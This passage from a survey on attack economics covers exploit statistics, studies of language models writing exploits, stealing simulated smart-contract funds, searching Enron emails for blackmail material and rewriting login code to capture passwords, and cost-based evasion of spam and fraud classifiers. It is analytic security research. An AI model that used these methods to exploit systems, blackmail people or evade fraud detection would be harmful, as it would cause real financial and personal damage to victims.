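The model also predicts that when attackers do switch to a new flaw in the same program, the new flaw will usually be in a different version. This held for plug-ins. For office software there were no such switches to compare. For servers the result was mixed. Switches within a version were about as common as switches between versions, and sometimes more common, though the difference could be due to chance. For Internet Explorer the prediction failed until the researchers removed one pair of vulnerabilities. The exploit for one was essentially a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, so it would have taken almost no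 effort to write. That explanation fits the model, but it came after the result was known, so it is weaker support than a successful prediction would have been.

Allodi and colleagues also ran a regression on the number of machines attacked. With controls for the type and location of the machine, every coefficient had the sign the model predicted, but the regression explained only about 13 per cent of the variation. Other explanations are possible, such as that few people can write good exploits or that attackers have trouble finding suppliers. The data include only attacks that Symantec detected, which probably makes attackers look slower than they are, because antivirus software is better at recognising old exploits than new ones.

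Evidence from a criminal market supports the idea that costs matter to attackers. For *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, Allodi (2018) gained access to a Russian forum where criminals traded exploits. Standalone exploit packages cost about $3,000 on average, and renting a kit of ready-made exploits for three weeks cost about $700. When the price of an exploit doubled, the odds that criminals were using it on a large scale halved. An exploit with a 50% chance of mass use would thus have a one-in-three chance at twice the price. Half of the exploits in the rental kits were more than nine months old when they first appeared on the market.

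This is a correlation from one market, and Allodi cautions that the numbers may differ elsewhere. In an earlier study of his, the top 10 per cent of vulnerabilities accounted for 90 per cent of attacks. The market may explain this concentration, because many criminals rent the same few exploits and so share the cost of developing them.

### How many vulnerabilities attackers exploit

More recent counts also show that attackers use a small minority of published vulnerabilities, though the estimated share varies. Tsarfaty and Begam's study for Microsoft, *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (2026), linked about 2,000 of the nearly 383,000 vulnerabilities disclosed since 1999 to real attacks, according to Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities*. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of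 exploitation appeared in the first half of the year. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) gives figures from Google's threat researchers for January to August 2026, and Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* gives an older estimate.

| Count | What the share measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Vulnerabilities disclosed in January–August 2026 that attackers have already used | 0.23% |
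| Microsoft | Vulnerabilities disclosed since 1999 that researchers have linked to real attacks | 0.5% |
| VulnCheck (Garrity) | Vulnerabilities of any age first known to be exploited in January–June 2026, relative to the number published in that period | 1.4% |
| Cyentia | All published vulnerabilities for which anyone has observed exploitation activity | about 6% |

The highest estimate is 26 times the lowest, so anyone using one of these shares in a risk calculation should first check what was counted. Google's figure is low partly because attackers have had little time to use vulnerabilities disclosed this year. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, draws on reports from many organisations, which tends to raise the count.

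The VulnCheck ratio has fallen from a peak of 2.7 per cent in late 2023, but attackers have not become less active. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited vulnerabilities rose 10 per cent from the previous six months, while the number published rose 45 per cent. The number published in 2026 passed 100,000 in November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). About 200 vulnerabilities were attacked within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, much as in the two previous years. This is roughly what we would expect if attackers' effort, rather than the supply of flaws, limited exploitation.

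Google's count is weaker evidence for that reading. Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Its researchers suggest that AI tools may be making it easier to turn published flaws into exploits.

Attackers' choices also fit a model in which they seek a return. In the Microsoft data, flaws that let an attacker run commands on a server make up 20 per cent of disclosed vulnerabilities and 37 per cent of exploited ones. Cross-site scripting flaws, which mainly affect websites and give less control, make up 15 per cent of disclosed vulnerabilities and 4 per cent of exploited ones. These figures imply that attackers have used about 1 in 100 of the server flaws and 1 in 700 of the scripting flaws.

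### How soon exploitation begins

Allodi and colleagues found that attackers took years to move to new exploits, but recent headlines report delays of days. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before a patch existed. The figure for 2018 was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Data from the security company Rapid7, reported in Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026), also suggest that attackers move fast.

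VulnCheck's median is much longer, though it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows why an average can mislead.

| Time from publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 26% | 32% |
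| More than a year | 36% | 30% |

Attackers had used almost a quarter of these vulnerabilities by the day of publication, but the first evidence that they had used another 30 per cent came more than a year later. The share exploited within a month barely changed, from 38 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026. The median fell mainly because fewer of the newly exploited vulnerabilities were over a year old.

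All these times describe only the vulnerabilities that attackers eventually used. Attackers may therefore ignore the great majority of flaws and still exploit the most valuable ones before a patch exists. A defender can't safely wait to see which group a new flaw belongs to. According to Cybernews, Microsoft's median patching times are about two weeks for Windows workstations and more than a year for some network appliances.

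### Attackers outside these models

State-backed groups and others who want one particular target don't face the targeting constraint, because they already know whom to attack. They may also accept very high costs. If a company's designs are worth $10 million to a foreign government and each attempt costs $100,000, an attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 1 in 100. Allodi notes that such attackers adapt their exploits to the target, and doubts that assigning probabilities to their attacks is meaningful. We can therefore learn little about them from his data on mass attacks. Google Cloud reports that espionage groups deliberately choose routers and other network devices that usually lack security monitoring, which suggests that they care more about avoiding detection than about the cost of an exploit.

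Even mass attackers ignore a flaw only while easier ones remain. Allodi and colleagues suggest that instead of updating a program, a defender might filter out attacks on the one vulnerability that criminals are using. This can work well for a single company, because its choice hardly affects the attackers' income. If everyone did it, the old exploit would stop working, and the machines it used to reach would count as new for the next one. In the example above, the second exploit added 1 per cent of machines and wasn't worth its cost of $100,000. If filtering raised that share to 20 per cent, the exploit would be worth $133,000 and the attacker would develop it.

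## What changes when attacks become cheaper

Filtering made the second exploit worth writing by raising its value. A lower development cost could have the same effect. If the exploit had cost less than $6,600 to develop, the attacker would have written it even to reach only 1 per cent more machines. Large language models can write code, so they may reduce this cost and several others.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, start from a simple formula for what an attack is worth:

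$$V = g\,n - K$$

Here $n$ is the number of victims, $g$ the profit from each, and $K$ the cost of finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it. $K$ depends only weakly on how many people use the software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than one for a program with ten million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals mostly ignore small programs. They also treat all victims alike, because adapting the attack to each one would take human work, which would reduce $g$.

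### Finding targets

Some of the best cost data come from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. In a project for the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, Xiao, Killian and colleagues started with 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain between April and October 2025. They filtered these by simple criteria, such as recent trading and at least $1,000 of available funds, which left 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. An AI agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 then examined each contract once on a simulated copy of the blockchain.

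The scan cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The agent found two new flaws and wrote exploits that took $3,694 in simulated money. On average, each flaw brought in $1,847 and cost $1,738 to find, for a net profit of $109.

At these figures, Herley's targeting constraint nearly disappears. With attempts costing $1.22 each and a success yielding $1,847, an attacker needs one success in 1,514 attempts to break even. The agent succeeded on about one contract in 1,425, so crude filters were selective enough. If each attempt had instead taken $100 of a specialist's time, the attacker would have needed about one success in 18.

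Two successes are too few to establish a rate, and the larger one, worth about $2,500, would not have covered the cost of the scan by itself. The costs also exclude the researchers' labour. But profits this close to zero are very sensitive to costs. Xiao and colleagues found that over four generations of Anthropic's Claude models, the median amount of text a model had to process per successful exploit fell by 70 per cent. If the scan became 70 per cent cheaper, the profit per flaw would rise from $109 to about $1,330, and one exploitable contract in 5,000 would be enough to break even.

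Smart contracts are unusually easy to search because their code and balances are public, whereas most people's finances are not.

### Building the exploit

To test whether a model could find flaws in software that few people use, Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54 as vulnerable, and the researchers confirmed 19 of these, including three high-severity flaws. The run cost $270, or $90 per high-severity flaw, but people had to check the results because the model couldn't yet build working exploits. The researchers thought such attacks were unlikely to be profitable at the time. Companies with millions of users paid an average reward of only $501 for a similar kind of flaw.

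A year later, models were much better at writing exploits. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report three tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model their employer, Anthropic, had withheld from general release.

| Test | What the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with the patches that fixed them | Ran code of its choice on 21 |
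| ExploitGym | 898 known flaws in widely used software, with some protections switched off | Exploited 157 as intended within two hours |
| SCONE-bench | 12 smart contracts that attackers had exploited in 2026 | Took about $35 million in simulation |

No other model completed the V8 task in the same setup, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 exploited only 15 of the 898 flaws in ExploitGym. Cheng and colleagues also report that simulated revenue from smart contracts has been doubling every 0.7 months. That trend depends heavily on which contracts are in the test. In Xiao and colleagues' earlier version, two of the 19 flaws that models exploited accounted for 92 per cent of the money.

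In all three tests, the model worked on software that was already known to be vulnerable. A criminal would also have to pay for searches that find nothing, which made up nearly all the cost of scanning the 2,849 contracts. To use a V8 exploit, an attacker would still have to lure a victim to a malicious page and then break out of the browser's remaining protections, because controlling V8 gives control of only one tab. A simulated blockchain also has no owners who might move their money and no rival thieves. In Xiao and colleagues' study, a well-meaning outsider rescued the funds exposed by one of the new flaws. Four days after the agent found the other flaw, a real attacker exploited it and took about $1,000, so at least one of the simulated opportunities was real.

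An agent tested on past attacks can also look up the answer. In an experiment described in a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, an agent wrote profitable exploits for 10 of 20 past incidents. The researchers then found that it had looked up the original attackers' transactions and worked from those.

A cheaper model can be better value for an attacker than a more expensive one. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), which replays 200 smart-contract incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3 per cent at $4.45 per case, and DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6 per cent at $0.37. DeepSeek V4 therefore achieved about seven-eighths of the score for a twelfth of the price.

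A working exploit may be worth much less than the ones governments and brokers buy. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) discusses an earlier test in which about $4,000 of attempts with Claude produced two crude exploits for Firefox, with some of the browser's security features removed. In 2024 one broker was offering up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit. Buyers at that price want exclusive access to an exploit that works reliably on a fully protected target, and the cost of $2,000 per crude exploit is a poor guide to what it takes to supply one.

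### Tailoring the attack

Ransomware attackers typically make the same threat to every victim. Carlini and colleagues asked whether a model could instead work out what each victim would pay most to protect. They used half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

The researchers first searched for passwords. A conventional tool found just over 300 for $1.50, but slightly more than 30 per cent of the items it flagged were false alarms. A language model found more than 600, with under 5 per cent false alarms, for $60 to $100. They calculated that the extra cost would be worthwhile if each password were worth more than about 40 cents.

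The researchers then looked for blackmail material by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails together and asking it to describe everyone that person was writing to. Without further help, the model correctly worked out that one employee was having an affair with a colleague. It had to connect hints spread over many messages, which a keyword search would have missed.

Processing all the emails this way would have cost several thousand dollars. If the cost was $3,000 and the affair was the only usable secret, the blackmailer would need to expect more than $3,000 from that one victim. If only one such victim in ten paid, the payment would have to exceed $30,000. The researchers also searched a million images from the web, at about a cent per image, and found 12 with sensitive financial information, or one for every $830 or so. They acknowledge that some of their attacks were "still too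 expensive to scale widely today".

However, they expected prices to fall, and had some reason to. GPT-4o mini found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of the price. A similar fall would reduce the cost of the blackmail search for all 150 employees to a few tens of dollars.

Language models could already adapt an attack to different computer systems cheaply. On five web servers running different software, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the login code and changed it to send every password to the attacker. The only step it failed was restarting one of the servers. Any competent programmer with the same access could do this to one site, but doing it to thousands by hand would take too long. The attack also gets around slow password hashing, because the attacker records each password at login and doesn't have to guess it.

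Some victims also used to be more expensive to exploit because of the language they wrote in. When Carlini and colleagues translated a sample of the emails, the conventional tool found 21 passwords in the Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin versions, less than a tenth as many as in English. The language model's results varied by about 6 per cent between languages.

### Turning access into money

In another test by Carlini and colleagues, a model operated a bank's website from inside a victim's browser and filled in a $500 transfer, at a cost of about $3. The researchers had to assume a flaw that let them control the page. The real bank would have stopped the transfer by asking the customer to confirm the new recipient. A thief who got past that check would still have to find a money mule without the model's help.

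*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which a language model explores a computer, picks out valuable files, attacks them and writes a personalised ransom note, all for about 70 cents. The prototype starts on a machine that the attacker has already broken into and stops before negotiation and payment, so the 70 cents leaves out most of a real gang's costs.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, 2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would affect ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Some doubted that ransoms would rise much, because gangs already base their demands on what a company can afford, and asking for more might put it out of business. Others thought AI could help gangs find crueller threats, such as harming hospital patients. The study also reports a strong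 consensus that victims' means limit ransoms, but this consensus was among language models playing the part of experts.

The human experts also disagreed about whether AI would bring in new gangs. Technical skill may not be the main barrier to entry. The LockBit gang, for example, required a deposit of one bitcoin from criminals who wanted to use its ransomware, and a gang also needs a reputation before victims will take its threats seriously. The experts still expected AI to increase total losses.

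Smart contracts are the main exception to this bottleneck. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) notes that a successful exploit often transfers the money instantly and irreversibly. The thief may have to launder it, but doesn't need a mule.

### Whether defenders gain more

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software. Pesoli and colleagues argue that this is where the larger near-term change lies, but that finding flaws faster moves the bottleneck to checking and repairing them. They calculate the cost of an accepted fix as

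$$\frac{C_{\text{search}} + C_{\text{check}} + C_{\text{repair}} + C_{\text{release}}}{N s}$$

where $N$ is the number of reports and $s$ the share that turn out to be genuine. If a model makes searching free but produces many false reports, the other terms may grow.

In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 generated 112 reports of possible flaws in Firefox. Mozilla, which makes the browser, accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities, so its reviewers had about five reports to read for each vulnerability. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that if each report took an expert between half an hour and two hours, checking alone would cost between $255 and $2,545 per vulnerability. These figures are illustrative and do not show what Mozilla actually spent. Attackers have less checking to do, because they lose only the failed attempt when a lead is false.

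Mozilla could cope with a much larger number. It reported that Mythos Preview found 271 bugs for a single Firefox release, and it already had systems for testing, removing duplicates and shipping patches. Developers of small programs can be harder to reach. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws in Chrome extensions, only one developer replied and fixed the problem. Xiao and colleagues had no way to contact the developer of the contract that a thief later robbed. Cheaper search therefore probably helps defenders most in well-staffed projects and attackers most in neglected ones, the same small programs that used to be too unprofitable to attack.

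### What criminals have done so far

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) uses data from underground forums and similar sources to examine what attackers are doing, whereas the experiments above measure what they could do. Criminals had begun using AI in large, low-profit schemes such as click fraud and to automate routine administration. The study found no broad fall in the skill needed for cybercrime, partly because beginners already relied on ready-made scripts and exploits. AI-assisted programming had become widespread by 2026, but only already skilled people used it effectively.

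Underground forums reveal little about state-backed groups, which may be further ahead. According to Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink*, two thefts in April 2026 took almost $600 million from blockchain-based financial services. Investigators suspected groups linked to North Korea and thought they had used AI to choose targets and design exploits. The number of attacks on such services almost doubled from March to a record in April, and most were small, which is consistent with a lower cost per attack. But the investigators inferred the use of AI from the thefts' sophistication and the sudden rise in attacks, without direct evidence.

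Criminals may also be using AI to take money from ordinary companies. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports a warning from CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, about attacks that abuse trusted business processes to trigger payments.

### Which attacks become profitable

Suppose AI makes building, finding and tailoring attacks ten times cheaper but leaves the cost of turning access into money unchanged. The figures in this table are invented and given in dollars per victim.

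| Attack | Expected gain | Building | Finding and tailoring | Cashing out | Profit before | Profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic ransomware, popular program | 20 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 13 | 14.80 |
| Generic ransomware, obscure program | 20 | 20 | 1 | 5 | −6 | 12.90 |
| Tailored blackmail | 30 | 1 | 40 | 5 | −16 | 20.90 |
| Bank transfer through a mule | 50 | 1 | 4 | 60 | −15 | −10.50 |

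If gains and defences stay the same, lower costs can only add to the set of profitable attacks. As every cost approaches zero, the set grows to include every attack that the worst-case model permits and that brings the attacker any gain. The fall in costs hardly affects the attack that was already profitable, but it moves tailored blackmail from least profitable to most profitable. A defender who had set priorities by counting past attacks would have seen only the attack in the first row. The bank transfer stays unprofitable even if the other costs fall to zero, because cashing out costs more than the attack brings in. Sabotage that earns nothing also stays outside the set, unless someone has another reason to do it.

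The cost of cashing out might even rise. If the supply of mules is fixed and thieves have more stolen accounts to empty, they will compete for the same mules and pay more for each. Thieves would then lose more than $10.50 per victim on the bank transfer, even though every technical step was cheaper.

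## Adversarial examples when changing an input costs money

A bank that screens payments with a machine-learning model can estimate what a thief would have to spend to get past it. Suppose the bank is choosing between two fraud detection models. To get a fraudulent payment past model A, the thief has to change the email address and the phone number, which costs $25 in total. Getting past model B takes only one change, a different kind of payment card, which costs $150. On a $100 fraud, the thief would make $75 by evading A but lose $50 by evading B, so B protects the bank better against this fraud, even though counting changes would favor A.

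Counting changes gives the wrong ranking because it treats them all as equally expensive. A perturbation set that lets every feature move by up to $\epsilon$ has the same weakness. Evading model B costs $150, which makes smaller frauds unprofitable, but a thief would still earn $350 from a $500 fraud.

### Two kinds of cost

Researchers also use "cost-sensitive" for work on the cost of the defender's own mistakes. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Zhang and Evans adapted a method for training provably robust classifiers so that it measured robustness by the cost of the resulting mistakes rather than their number.

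*Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack, 2019) studies attacks designed to raise the cost of a classifier's mistakes. The classifier has a table of costs $C_{AB}$ for predicting class $A$ when the truth is $B$, and picks the class with the lowest expected cost. If missing a malignant tumour costs 200 and a false alarm costs 5, the classifier should report a malignant tumour whenever the probability of one is above 5/205, or about 2.4 per cent.

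They tested this on photographs, using the same two costs and treating 100 of 1,000 image classes as dangerous. An attack that aimed for random wrong labels reduced a classifier's accuracy from 68.3 to 57.0 per cent and raised the average cost per image from 6.47 to 8.44. An attack that aimed to raise the cost reduced accuracy only to 60.1 per cent but raised the average cost to 13.94. When the classifier picked the label with the lowest expected cost instead of the most probable one, that attack raised the average cost only to 3.50, though accuracy fell to 49.2 per cent.

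The attacker in these tests could still alter every pixel for free, up to a fixed limit. Modelling attack costs means putting a price on the alterations themselves. A bank may need to know both what a missed fraud costs the bank and what disguising the fraud costs the thief.

### Spammers who pay for each change

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled a spammer who pays for every change to a message and gains a fixed amount if it gets through. The filter, a naive Bayes classifier, scores each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocks the message if the total score is above a threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that bring the total below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain. In the simplest version, getting through is worth 20 and each added word costs 1, so the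 spammer can afford to add about 20 words.

Dalvi and colleagues then designed a filter that anticipates this. For each incoming message $x'$, it works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into $x'$. If $A(x)$ is the disguised version of $x$, the probability that a spam message arrives looking like $x'$ is

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x\,:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

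A message padded with harmless words is suspicious if a spammer trying to minimise costs would have produced it from a common kind of spam.

One of the test collections had 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were undisguised. When the spammer added words, it missed all 481, while the filter designed to anticipate the spammer's changes missed 93. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

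The new filter also blocked slightly fewer legitimate messages. A spammer who disguises everything rarely sends plain spam, so a message that looks like plain spam is more likely to be legitimate.

The test favoured the filter, which was given the spammer's exact costs, while the spammer kept preparing messages for the old filter. Dalvi and colleagues also let both sides keep adapting, and the filter's performance then kept alternating between two levels. Words that spammers had used as padding began to count as signs of spam, so spammers dropped them, and after a while the filter treated the words as harmless again.

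Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real spammers don't know how the filter scores each word. In their model, the spammer can only send test messages to an account and see which ones the filter blocks. They asked how many tests the spammer needs to find an altered message that gets past the filter at close to the minimum cost.

They answered this for linear classifiers, which include naive Bayes. If the features can take any value, a spammer can get as close to the minimum cost as desired, using a number of tests that grows only polynomially with the number of features. A near-cheapest disguise changes only the feature with the greatest weight relative to its price. The spammer can find that feature by using the tests to estimate the weights.

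If each word is either present or absent and every change costs the same, the guarantee is weaker. The spammer starts with a harmless message that gets through and lists its differences from the ideal sales pitch. At each step the spammer undoes one difference, or replaces two with a single new one, as long as the result still gets through. Lowd and Meek prove that when no such step remains, the remaining differences cost at most twice the minimum.

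In practice the disguises cost less than that. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and ran the attack with a list of 1,000 common English words. Against naive Bayes, the median disguise changed 34 words and took about 25,000 test messages. Against a maximum entropy filter, another linear classifier, it changed 12 words and took about 10,000. Across all the word lists they tried, more than half of the disguises cost within 17 per cent of the minimum, and none cost more than 50 per cent above it. These figures exclude the 16 per cent of naive Bayes runs and 28 per cent of maximum entropy runs in which the spammer never found a word that mattered.

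Lowd and Meek count test messages but don't put a price on them. At a hundredth of a cent each, the figure in the phishing example above, 25,000 test messages would cost $2.50, and the spammer could then send the disguised message to millions of people. Unless the email provider limits or punishes such testing, not knowing how the filter works adds very little to the attacker's cost.

### Budgets and profit margins

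After researchers discovered adversarial examples in image classifiers, they largely switched from measuring changes to an input by price to measuring them by distance. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, returned to prices for tabular data, meaning records with columns such as salary, device type and marital status. Distance has no obvious meaning for such records. Nobody can say whether a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible, and a thief who gets $2,000 past a fraud detector instead of $200 makes more money even though the change is very visible.

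Kireev and colleagues define two attackers. Let $c(x,x')$ be the price of turning record $x$ into $x'$, and $g(x)$ the gain if the altered record gets through. A cost-bounded attacker will use any evasion that fits a fixed attack budget:

$$c(x,x') \le \varepsilon$$

A utility-bounded attacker goes ahead only if the profit is at least some margin $\tau$:

$$g(x) - c(x,x') \ge \tau$$

If the disguise doesn't change the gain, the utility-bounded attacker in effect has a separate budget for each record, $\varepsilon(x) = g(x) - \tau$.

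A cost-bounded attacker with $100 to spend can evade the bank's model A but not its model B, whatever the payment is worth. A utility-bounded attacker who wants a profit of at least $50 will evade A on any fraud of $75 or more, and B on any fraud of $200 or more. A bank that assumed a fixed budget of $100 would wrongly consider B safe against a $5,000 fraud.

Kireev and colleagues search for evasions by changing a record one feature at a time. At each step, the search tries every permitted change to a single feature and keeps the one that moves the model's score most per dollar. It repeats this until the record evades the model or the budget runs out. The attacker needs to see the model's scores but not its parameters. The search can miss cheaper evasions, because one expensive change may make several others unnecessary. In tests on fraud data, at least half the evasions it found cost the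 minimum possible. The average cost was 1.8 times the minimum, and a few evasions cost over 100 times the minimum.

The search is too slow for training, because a single attack can require thousands of evaluations of the model. Training instead uses an approximation in which the attacker can move gradually between categories, so that going halfway from Android to iPhone costs half the price. If some new values of a feature are cheaper than others, the attacker pays the lowest price for any of them. The program can then follow gradients, as in min-max training, and scale back any set of changes that exceeds the budget. The approximation allows impossible inputs, such as a device that is half Android and half iPhone, but it also allows every change that a real attacker could afford. Training against a utility-bounded attacker works the same way, except that each record has its own budget.

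Kireev and colleagues used three public datasets. The first contained about 600,000 card transactions. The thief could change the device type for 10 cents, the email domain for 20 cents and the type of card for $20, and the gain was the amount of the transaction. The second contained about 300,000 home-loan applications, and the gain was the amount of credit. Applying on a different weekday cost 10 cents, a fake diploma cost $1,000, and raising a credit score halfway to the maximum cost $10,000. The third covered about 3,400 Twitter accounts, some of them bots whose owners could buy likes and retweets.

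Robust training was unnecessary on the Twitter data. A model that ignored every feature an attacker could pay to change was 77.3 per cent accurate, compared with 77.5 per cent for a model that used all the features. Ignoring the features an attacker could change reduced accuracy more on the card fraud data, from 75.5 to 68.5 per cent, and on the loan data, from 68.0 to 55.6 per cent, where random guessing gets about 50 per cent.

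Attacks on undefended models were profitable. Against a neural network for detecting card fraud, attackers could disguise almost every record and made an average profit of $125. Robust training helped when it matched the attacker. When a model was trained against a fixed budget, only attackers who spent more than that budget made a profit. Training against utility-bounded attackers reduced their success on both datasets. On the loan data, even training that ignored attacks earning less than $1 million cut the success rate by 40 per cent without reducing accuracy.

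Training against utility-bounded attackers also gave some protection against cost-bounded ones, but training against cost-bounded attackers protected less reliably against utility-bounded ones. On card fraud, training against a fixed budget of $30 worked but reduced accuracy so much that ignoring the alterable features would have been better. On loans it helped little, and with a budget of $4,000 the attackers' average profit rose.

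That last result may look worse than it is, because the average covers only successful attacks. A defence that stopped attacks on small loans but missed those on large ones would raise the average even if attackers earned less in total, though it would still have protected the wrong loans. Kireev and colleagues recommend training against utility-bounded attackers if the defender doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect.

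### Prices in decision trees

Security companies often use groups of decision trees instead of neural networks. Each tree sorts records by comparing one feature after another with a threshold, and the model combines the trees' results. Because the trees have no gradient to follow, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, build costs into the choice of thresholds.

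An expert rates the cost of raising each feature, and separately of lowering it, as negligible, low, medium or high. Each rating determines how far the attacker can move the feature in that direction, with higher costs allowing smaller changes. Suppose an attacker can raise a feature by 0.10 but lower it by only 0.02, and the training program is testing a threshold of 0.50. The attacker can then push any record between 0.40 and 0.52 across the threshold. The program assigns each of these records to whichever side makes the threshold perform worse, then chooses the threshold that performs best under these worst-case assignments.

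The ranges apply to each feature separately, so an attacker can move every feature to its limit as freely as a single one. Kireev and colleagues criticise limits of this kind for ignoring the total cost. Chen and colleagues do add up the costs when they test the finished models.

They tested the method on about 187,000 malicious tweets, which linked to spam pages, and about 236,000 harmless ones. Spam links usually pass through a chain of redirecting servers. The 25 features included the length of this chain, which a spammer can reduce at low cost, and the number of domains sharing the servers that host the final page. Lowering that number is expensive because the spammer has to rent more servers from companies that tolerate criminal content.

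Chen and colleagues trained models with 19 different sets of ranges. The best of these cost-based models made evasion 10.6 times as expensive as for an ordinary model, while accuracy fell from 99.4 to 96.5 per cent. A comparison model that allowed every feature to move by the same amount made evasion even more expensive, at 15.6 times the ordinary model's figure, but it wrongly flagged 12 per cent of harmless tweets, compared with 4 per cent for the cost-based model.

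### How accurate the prices have to be

Kireev and colleagues took some prices from darknet markets, such as $20 for a stolen payment card and $10 for a SIM card. They set others by judgement, including $1,000 for a diploma and $10,000 for a credit score. Chen and colleagues asked for less precision, since an expert may know that renting a server costs more than registering a domain name without knowing either price. They still had to turn the ratings into numbers, and the numbers they used made a large difference.

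The table compares four of their cost-based models with three in which every feature can move by the same amount. Feature values run from 0 to 1. In all four cost-based models, the range for negligible-cost features is three times the range for high-cost ones, so these models differ only in how far the attacker can move the features overall. The last column gives the average weighted cost of the cheapest evasion.

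| Training | How far a feature can move | Accuracy | Harmless tweets flagged | Cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.009 |
| Same range for all | 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.070 |
| Same range for all | 0.05 | 94.5% | 7.3% | 0.109 |
| Same range for all | 0.10 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.133 |
| Cost-based | 0.03 to 0.09 | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.090 |
| Cost-based | 0.05 to 0.15 | 96.6% | 4.9% | 0.072 |
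| Cost-based | 0.08 to 0.24 | 93.1% | 9.2% | 0.057 |
| Cost-based | 0.10 to 0.30 | 92.3% | 12.2% | 0.044 |

With the narrowest ranges, the cost-based model does better on every measure than the model with a uniform range of 0.03. Widening its ranges by two-thirds removes almost all of that advantage. With ranges more than three times as wide as the narrowest, the cost-based model is less accurate than the uniform model with a range of 0.05, flags more harmless tweets and costs less than half as much to evade. Four of the 19 cost-based models were worse than that uniform model on accuracy, false alarms and all four of Chen and colleagues' cost measures. The comparison is imperfect because the uniform models were trained with a different algorithm.

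These results complicate some advice from Kireev and colleagues. They point out that a defender needs only a lower bound on prices, not exact prices, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. That reasoning is correct, but assuming lower prices during training doesn't guarantee that the model will withstand the attacker with low costs. Among the cost-based models in the table, those trained against more capable attackers were easier to evade, although the opposite was true of the models with uniform ranges.

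Overestimating prices is dangerous because the attacker can afford more changes than the defender planned for. When Kireev and colleagues trained a model against a budget of $10 and attacked it with a budget of $1,000, the attacker made large profits. If every change costs at least a third of what the defender believed, an evasion that the defender priced at $150 still costs at least $50. The tolerable error depends on how the defender uses the estimate. The bank should still prefer model B to model A unless the card's true price is below $25, a sixth of the bank's estimate. But B no longer deters a $100 fraud if the card costs less than $100, a third below the estimate. Nobody has established a general limit, and Kireev and colleagues say the effects of wrong cost models need more study.

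Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a fixed price list can be wrong in several ways. It may leave out the cost of being detected, which Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model includes. If one in five attempts to evade model A cost the thief $500, the expected profit of $75 on a $100 fraud would become a loss of $25. Adding up separate prices can also mislead, because two changes that are cheap separately may be impossible together, as in the network traffic that elShehaby and Matrawy studied.

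Prices based on labour may also fall quickly. Kireev and colleagues set the price of a new email domain at twice that of a new device type because people usually have to register email addresses by hand. In experiments by Carlini and colleagues in 2025, language models did other manual parts of an attack for a few dollars or less. The price of a stolen card depends more on supply than on labour, so a fraud model that relies on the $20 card will probably stay expensive to evade for longer than one that relies on the 20-cent email address.

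## Prediction games between a learner and those who supply its data

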